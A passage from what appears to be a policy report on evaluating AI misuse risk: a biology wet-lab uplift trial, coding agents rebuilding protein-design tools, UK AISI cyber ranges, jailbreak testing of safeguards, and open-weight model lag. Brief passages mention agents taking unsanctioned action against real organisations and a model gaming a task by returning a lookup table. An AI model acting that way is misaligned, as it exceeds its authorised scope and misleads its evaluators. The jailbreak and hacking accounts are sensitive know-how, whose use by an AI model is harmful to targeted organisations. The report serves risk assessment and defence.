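That interval is wide enough to include models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial lost much of its ability to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

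Most of the other measures favoured the group with models. On the cell task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

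The group with AI models and the group without them both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The large benefit that UK AISI found in written protocols did not fully carry over to this laboratory trial. Without models, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks. If models had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.7, about 25% of the model group would have done so. In fact 5.2% did, and even the top of the trial's interval corresponds to about 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so this does not contradict UK AISI's result, but a government should not treat a written protocol as a substitute for a laboratory result.

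The outcome surprised specialists. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would finish. One of the trial's authors wrote that several people had lowered their risk estimates somewhat in response, in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The trial also showed how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

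The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so a trial like this is too slow to inform the decision to release any particular model. The METR post suggests running one about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

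An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without a model. It found a hint of a benefit, but ten participants were far too few to settle the question.

### Why UK AISI's laboratory finding sounds different

UK AISI's report gives a more worrying impression. It says that in the institute's internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they can use a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Wet lab tasks involve handling real chemicals or biological samples.

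The findings probably differ because the studies measured different things. Active Site compared people who had a model with people who didn't. UK AISI reported only that some people with a model succeeded, and gave no success rate, number of participants or comparison group. Active Site could have said the same of its trial, since 53 people with models completed the cell task and four completed all the core tasks. But five people without a model also completed all the core tasks.

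The tasks may also have differed. UK AISI does not name its tasks or say how long its novices had to complete them. Difficulty varied widely in the Active Site trial, where more than half of the internet group completed the cell task but hardly anyone finished all three core tasks. Newer models could explain part of the gap, but probably not much, because the UK report covers models released up to October 2025 and Active Site's participants had the best ones available in summer 2025.

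In the Active Site trial, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit. Even a clear link would not prove that the models caused the success, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder, and people who get further have more to ask about.

UK AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish more of this work, but as of late October 2026 its list of updates did not include a full account. Until one appears, the Active Site trial is much better evidence on whether models help novices do more than they can with the internet alone.

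### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for Active Site's result is that text cannot teach people to work with their hands. Another is that the mid-2025 models gave bad advice. Which explanation is correct matters for forecasting, because newer models may give better advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The researchers, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Choosing the pieces is done on a computer and needs no manual skill.

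In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the manual work was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original count.

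If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but better advice shows only what the models can do. A new trial with people would be needed to show whether more of them finish.

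The wider argument is about "tacit knowledge", meaning skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that policymakers rely too heavily on the need for these skills as protection against misuse. According to the paper, beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The paper also argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

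The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without a model taught themselves to keep cells alive, which fits the argument that basic skills are attainable. Very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so combining the skills within eight weeks was still a serious obstacle.

Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules. The work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous there.

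Novices may also be the wrong group to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies of how much models help experts, but warns that these will be harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define in research that nobody has done before.

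### Coding agents that rebuild biological tools

Biologists also use specialised AI tools that design proteins or other molecules. Some developers keep the code private, partly to limit misuse. This offers little protection if a general-purpose model can rebuild a tool from its scientific paper, so UK AISI tested whether models could do this in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

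*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the full study, was a joint project with SecureBio. The researchers asked four coding agents to rebuild each tool, giving them the data needed to train it, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The agents saw either the summary of the original paper or the full text. The researchers compared one function of each rebuilt tool with the original, so a score of 100% means the two did equally well on one chosen measure.

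| Original tool | Average scores of the four agents, with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Private tool for designing molecules | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | No clear success | $31.24 |

Muthupandiyan and colleagues believe the agents scored above 100% because they concentrated harder on the measure being scored. These scores do not mean that the agents built better tools.

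For RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% by returning a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a tool to create new ones, as the task required. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost all of its designs lacked a type of folding common in natural proteins.

The agents may also have memorized some of the answers, because two of the tools are public and their code may have been in the agents' training data. The researchers found clear signs of memorization in 7 of 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17, mostly for ProteinMPNN. But 12 hours may have been too short for the hardest tool, RFdiffusion3. When the researchers ran its original training code under the same limits, it scored zero.

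The full paper made only a modest difference. It raised the average score for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% and had no consistent effect on the other two tools. Keeping code private, or even publishing only a summary, may therefore not prevent copying. But the agents did not have to find or collect any training data, and the researchers suggest exploring data controls to reduce misuse.

Copying a tool is still several steps away from causing harm. The score for the private tool measured whether its molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would affect the body. According to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI produces biological weapons", 2026), running a drug-discovery system in reverse can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These are computer designs, and somebody would still have to make the molecules.

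The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in July 2026 that combining a model with a specialised tool may create abilities that are not apparent when testers examine either one alone.

### The steps that no ethical test can cover

Active Site's participants did not have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory. They did a simplified version of the DNA work and never had to carry one product through the whole process. Future trials could include more of these steps by using harmless substitutes. The September review reports that AI agents have already beaten the typical expert on computer tests of DNA design, laboratory automation and getting orders past DNA suppliers' safety checks.

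Other steps cannot be tested ethically. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous agent, produce it in quantity or release it. They cannot measure how many people would fall ill, or how well doctors and public health agencies would respond. They also cannot recruit people who want to commit mass murder, or reproduce the secrecy and fear of arrest those people would work under.

Using a harmless substitute introduces its own errors, which can overstate or understate the risk. Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker might lack, and no reason to hide. But they could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, while a real attacker might have a year to practise.

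Experts can only estimate what happens in the untested steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future version of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated such a result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can check this judgement by experiment, but it suggests that they expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain in laboratory skill.

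### What is known about attempts at misuse

There is little public evidence of real attempts. MIT Technology Review Japan reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. The earlier warnings from MI5's head and from Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest interest among hostile groups, but they give little detail about what anyone did.

Anthropic's users may have been students, novelists, journalists or people testing the safeguards. Investigators would need evidence that somebody acted on the answer, for example by trying to obtain materials, to show a real attempt.

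Little of this evidence is likely to become public. AI companies hold records of conversations on their services, and security agencies have good reasons to keep investigations secret. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer. The small number of public reports is therefore a poor guide to how many people have tried.

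## Testing hacking ability, from puzzles to simulated company networks

Researchers can test hacking much more directly than biological misuse, because they can build a computer network, cut it off from the internet and let a model attack it. In April 2026 UK AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run. Neither network had a security team fighting back, which is the main reason these results cannot be used to predict how such an attack on a real company would end.

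### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the player exploits a weakness in a system to reach a piece of hidden text, called the flag. A simple puzzle might be a website whose login page mishandles certain kinds of input. The player finds the mistake, uses it to get past the login page and finds the flag in a file. Other puzzles involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without seeing its original code.

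The flag is either right or wrong, so testers do not need an expert or a second model to grade the answer, as they do with laboratory protocols. They can also run the same puzzle many times.

UK AISI sorts its puzzles into four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (The Decoder, August 2026) reports 70 tasks. At the two higher levels, each model gets five attempts and can use up to 50 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, per attempt.

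Scores on hacking puzzles have risen quickly. Two years before UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could barely manage beginner-level puzzles. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

When most models solve most of the puzzles, the scores no longer show which of two strong models is better. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be close to this point.

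Puzzles also make hacking easier in ways unrelated to technical difficulty. Unlike someone attacking a company, players know that a weakness exists, that somebody has solved the puzzle or at least designed it to be solvable, and that they can stop searching once they find the flag.

### Why separate skills do not make an attack

UK AISI points out that even its expert puzzles test individual skills in isolation. Real attacks often involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. The attacker has to find out which machines are on the network, steal login details, work out where they are accepted, and remember all of this while choosing what to try next.

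A good puzzle score does not guarantee a successful attack. Suppose a hypothetical attack has 32 steps and a model has a 73% chance of completing each one per try. Its chance of completing all 32 is about 1 in 24,000 if it gets one try at each step, and about 53% if it gets up to three.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and a failure at one often makes the next harder, so neither figure is a forecast. But the difference between them is large enough to show that recovering from mistakes, which short puzzles hardly test, can matter more than skill at any single step.

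### How a cyber range works

A cyber range tests a whole sequence of attack steps. In the ranges that UK AISI was using in spring 2026, experts had chained weaknesses together so that each successful step made the next one possible. The attack began with the intruder already inside the network.

The best-known simulated company network is The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out.

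*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent surveys the network, exploits weaknesses, steals login details, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers unfamiliar software. It repeatedly reasons about the situation, issues a command and reads the result before deciding what to do next. It runs these commands on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many standard hacking tools.

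Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more text than a model can consider at once, so the software around the model condenses the earlier part of the record as the run continues.

Testers record whether the model finished the attack and how many of the 32 steps it completed. The steps fall into nine milestones, which give a rougher measure of progress. Counting steps is useful while no model can finish, because pass-or-fail scoring would give every model a zero.

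Partial progress is harder to interpret as a measure of harm, because an extortionist who completes 22 of 32 steps may have nothing to demand money for, while an intruder who stops halfway may still have stolen passwords to sell.

### The results from April to August 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

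Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached the final step, step 32. Since the average across all ten was 22, the other seven must have averaged only about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6, so failed runs usually ended well short of the final step.

The same model could not complete UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computer systems that control physical machinery. UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching them.

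A few weeks later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a government that files its findings by model name may be relying on results from the weaker one.

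By August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, as The Decoder reported.

In April, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it network access. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

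Press coverage omitted some of that uncertainty. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that UK AISI had found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". UK AISI had not tested it on a hardened network (one with deliberately strengthened security), so it had no evidence either way.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built a new range, a hardened network called Zero Energy. It tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network where nobody has deliberately left one, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

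Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each computer runs endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity.

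The model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows systems an intruder can often log in with the hash alone.

In The Last Ones, experts knew before the first run that a complete attack was possible, because they had designed one. Zero Energy has no planted route, so nobody could be sure of that. If every model had failed, UK AISI might not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

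In the event, two of the three models succeeded every time they completed a run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its failure is still striking, because it had outperformed other models on The Last Ones only a few months earlier. Results on the older range were evidently no longer a good guide to what a model could do on a harder network, although UK AISI could not say how much harder Zero Energy is.

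The models also succeeded in a way UK AISI had never seen in its earlier ranges. They formed ideas about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI described this as original security research. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

The most widely repeated number comes from a single run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the model's fastest success, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The article also reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Some coverage set those five months beside the five hours, but as Thesis9 points out,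 this compares the time it takes to build a test with the time it takes to pass it, not the model with a human attacker.

Even the median cost would deter few criminal groups. Any protection against such an attack would have to come from the model's safeguards, the difficulty of getting into the company's network, or the people defending it. Zero Energy did not properly test any of these.

### How each missing feature affects the result

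Each difference between a simulated network and a real one has to be considered separately. Most of the differences below make an attack on a real company look easier than it would be, but several make it look harder.

UK AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards against helping with hacking. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, but not what the model itself can do, which the test was meant to measure. The difference matters less for anyone who gets around the safeguards or has permission to use a less restricted version. OpenAI offers such a version to approved security specialists and monitors how they use it.

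**Active defenders.** Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team or AI system that could respond to an attack, so the test also overstates the danger to a company that has either. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much defenders could matter. On several simulated networks, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time after the researchers added AI defenders.

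The effect varied widely between networks. In a simulated military network, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a simulated business, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, but did not stop the attack. The experiments are good evidence of the direction of the bias in the Zero Energy results, but poor evidence of its size. Nobody should subtract the same percentage from those results, because the experiments used models from early 2026 and many companies have no defender of that kind.

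A median run of 15.4 hours would also give a security team time to detect it, but only if someone is watching. A run that starts on a Friday evening could finish before anyone returns to work.

**Alarms.** On Zero Energy, as on the earlier ranges, nobody investigated when the model did something suspicious, so it could keep trying until something worked. In the invented example above, three tries at each step gave a 53% chance of success, while a single try gave almost none. A real network would fall between those extremes, depending on how often a failed attempt raises an alarm and how quickly someone acts on it.

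The models were also not told to avoid detection. With that instruction, they might have used stealthier methods, and those might have worked. The test overstates how well a noisy attack would work on a monitored network, but it doesn't measure how well a stealthy attack would work.

UK AISI intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break in through its outward-facing machines. A misconfigured router, the device that directs traffic between parts of a network, let them skip this stage. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and directly reach internal services, including the servers that check logins.

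The models still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting into one of the company's computers. The results therefore overstate a model's ability to break in from outside, and are much better evidence of what it could do once inside. In the extortion example earlier in this report, Zero Energy is evidence about taking over the network rather than gaining a foothold.

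This matters less than it may seem for companies whose staff sometimes click on malicious links, because an attacker can get a foothold in many ways that do not involve the model.

UK AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well on a simulated machine running inside another simulated machine. One of these features, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in an isolated part of the computer's memory. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. Both choices probably made the attack easier than it would be at a company that uses these features and installs updates promptly, though plenty of companies do neither.

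Zero Energy is a small, tidy network with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a large organisation. This makes the attack easier because there is less to search. But it also leaves fewer ways in, since there are no employees to trick and no neglected servers to exploit.

RAND also found in its tests that one AI model used access that a different model had gained earlier, which saved time and money. A company that has not fully cleaned up after a previous break-in may therefore be easier to attack than a newly built range, which would have no leftover access to use.

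The models worked without human help and had no internet access, so they could not look up unfamiliar software or download new tools. UK AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results, and that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". The results therefore understate what a capable criminal group could do with the same model.

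The run ended when the model had the administrator's password hash. The test did not measure whether the model could find valuable files, copy them out unnoticed, lock the company's machines or collect a ransom, though taking control of the administrator account makes most of these much easier.

These differences can't be combined into a probability that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a particular company. The results do support the more limited claim that a carefully designed network with ordinary automated protection is not enough to stop this model once it has internal access and nobody intervenes. This should worry any organisation that relies on good design and automated tools alone, as many smaller ones do.

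### What changed between April and December

UK AISI had listed the weaknesses of its own ranges in April, so it is possible to check which of them Zero Energy removed.

| Feature of a real company's network | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No route planted for the attacker | Missing | Present |
| Strong security design | Missing | Present, with some Windows features off |
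| Automated defensive software | Missing | Present |
| People or AI systems that respond to an attack | Missing | Missing |
| Consequences for setting off alarms | Missing | Mostly missing |
| Attacker has to get inside first | Missing by design | Missing by accident |

The improvements are to the simulated network, and the remaining gaps are mostly in how the company behaves during an attack. In April it was reasonable to discount a worrying range result because the target was weak and somebody had left a way in, but by December that objection no longer held. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, and the NCSC warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

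Part of the change came from the test and part from the models. UK AISI did not have Zero Energy in April, so its published results cannot show how Mythos Preview would have done on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, provides better evidence that the models improved, because UK AISI gave it and its two successors the same task. It could not complete the task at all, but both successors could do so reliably.

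### Tests that would close the remaining gaps

The most useful next step would be a range with defenders. UK AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. Testers would need to run each attack with and without defenders, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did, to measure how much difference the defenders make. They would also need to decide how good the defenders should be, because a model that gets past a two-person team may still fail against a large bank's security department.

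The foothold problem is easier to fix. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so UK AISI can measure the ability to break into the network separately from the ability to move around inside it.

Even a test on a defended range would not measure how much a model helps a human attacker. UK AISI did not measure this for the Astra models. Doing so would require an uplift trial like the ones in biology. As in those trials, people with some training might gain more than beginners, or they might gain less if the model can do the work without their help.

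Some evaluators have begun to test models on real products instead of simulated companies. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, asked models to find previously unreported weaknesses in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
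| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Like Zero Energy, these results show that GPT-6 Astra is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra still failed more than a third of the easy challenges and every elite one. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

Both kinds of test are relevant to OpenAI's decision to rate the Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack against hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

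UK AISI says that its results support the rating. The results fit the second description well, but they provide little evidence about the first, since Zero Energy was neither real nor critical. The second description does not mention defenders, so a model can meet it without having faced any.

The closest test to a real attack would be an authorised attack on a real company whose security staff do not know it is coming. Companies already hire human specialists to do this. Using a model instead is riskier, because agents in a UK AISI cyber evaluation have taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testing models on a copy of a real system is a safer compromise. UK AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The search turned up several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder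 impersonate other users. Because the models were working on behalf of the defenders, this does not show that a model could have broken in, but real engineers had made these mistakes and missed them.

### The time horizon and how fast it grows

Cyber ranges change too often to show a long-term trend, so UK AISI tracks progress over several years with a measure called the time horizon, which is based on its shorter tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need.

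UK AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length, in human time, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

The 16-minute figure applies only to tasks like the ones in the set. It is not how long the model worked, and it does not mean the model could do any 16-minute job in cybersecurity, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. The figure also applies only when the model can use no more than 2.5 million tokens on each task. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. UK AISI keeps the lower limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that this understates what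 the new ones can do.

UK AISI estimates how long the time horizons of the best models take to double by plotting them against the models' release dates. Its estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, the latter based on models released since late 2024. If the best model now has a horizon of 16 minutes, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

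Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than expected from either trend. In May, UK AISI said it was unclear whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate does not depend on any one model. When UK AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months UK AISI calculated from METR's separate software engineering tests. The figures for how long tasks take human experts are less reliable. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and UK AISI has few measured times for them, so a different set of long tasks could have produced a noticeably different horizon.

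The larger problem is that the tasks are too easy for the best models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the limit on tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once UK AISI removed the limit. If a model never fails, UK AISI can't measure the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so its horizon could be a little over 12 hours or much longer.

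Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because timing each one means paying an expert to work on it for days. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, making the tasks twice as long would keep them useful for less than five extra months.

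## Safeguards and downloadable models

UK AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off. A full assessment of a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, needs a second test with the safeguards on. For an open-weight model, the two results differ much less because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

### Why institutes test a model twice

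When safeguards are on, a model that cannot carry out an attack may score as low as one that can but refuses. The difference matters to a government because the second model's safety depends on its safeguards, while the first poses no such threat even if it is stolen. Testing with safeguards off shows whether a model has the ability, and testing with them on shows how much of that ability an ordinary user can access.

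Treating the result with safeguards off as what users can do today overstates the present risk. In the hypothetical extortion example, safeguards that stopped 80% of attackers cut payments from 15 to 5 per 1,000 attempts, so a minister who overlooked the safeguards would expect three times as many payments as would occur.

The result with safeguards off still matters because safeguards can fail, and because the hacking abilities they block have tended to appear some months later in a model that anyone can download.

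### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, companies often run other models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and try to detect and ban malicious users.

A jailbreak is a way past these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. UK AISI's specialists pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. In tests of biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, they took 10 minutes with one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. They took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, with another model released six months later, and had to develop a new technique.

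UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But as the 10-minute result shows, a novice may only have to find and apply an attack that is already public. The 7 hours measure how long the first successful attacker worked. How long the protection lasts after that depends on whether the technique spreads and how quickly the company responds. The comparison also covers only two models, too few to establish a rate of improvement for the industry.

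By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Basic, widely available techniques worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. A model's safeguards were often much easier to bypass on subjects other than biological misuse, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

How well models resisted attacks seemed to depend much more on the effort companies put into their defences than on the models' general ability. Using attacks from a public competition, UK AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and more capable models were not reliably harder to defeat.

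A successful jailbreak does not mean that the model's answer was useful. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model's compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The jailbreaks did produce answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards, so an attacker who succeeds has roughly the model's full ability. That ability may still not be enough, as the Active Site trial showed for novices in a laboratory.

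The 10-minute and 7-hour times are for models released in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI also reported that the safeguards of several open-weight models were very easy to bypass.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

Open-weight models have advantages. An organisation can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. Hugging Face also used them for defence when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

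The same openness makes most safeguards ineffective. Users can remove trained refusals with little compute and leave out any monitoring software. The developer cannot ban anyone or fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

In practice, testers have hardly needed to remove safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals easily. The safeguards on Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting attacks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not refuse anything.

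A developer can instead try to keep the ability out of the model by removing harmful material from the training data. UK AISI described early evidence for this approach in 2025 but said it was unclear how effective or well targeted it could be. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

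### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

To estimate the lag, UK AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was four months. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

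UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' abilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

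The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far on The Last Ones than the other models.

### Three tests of Kimi models

In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but it solved only 40% of one set of hacking puzzles, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also counted downloads, which help show how much a release matters. K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

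UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They published the results a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights, so this time the institutes reported before the public could download the model. But they could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.

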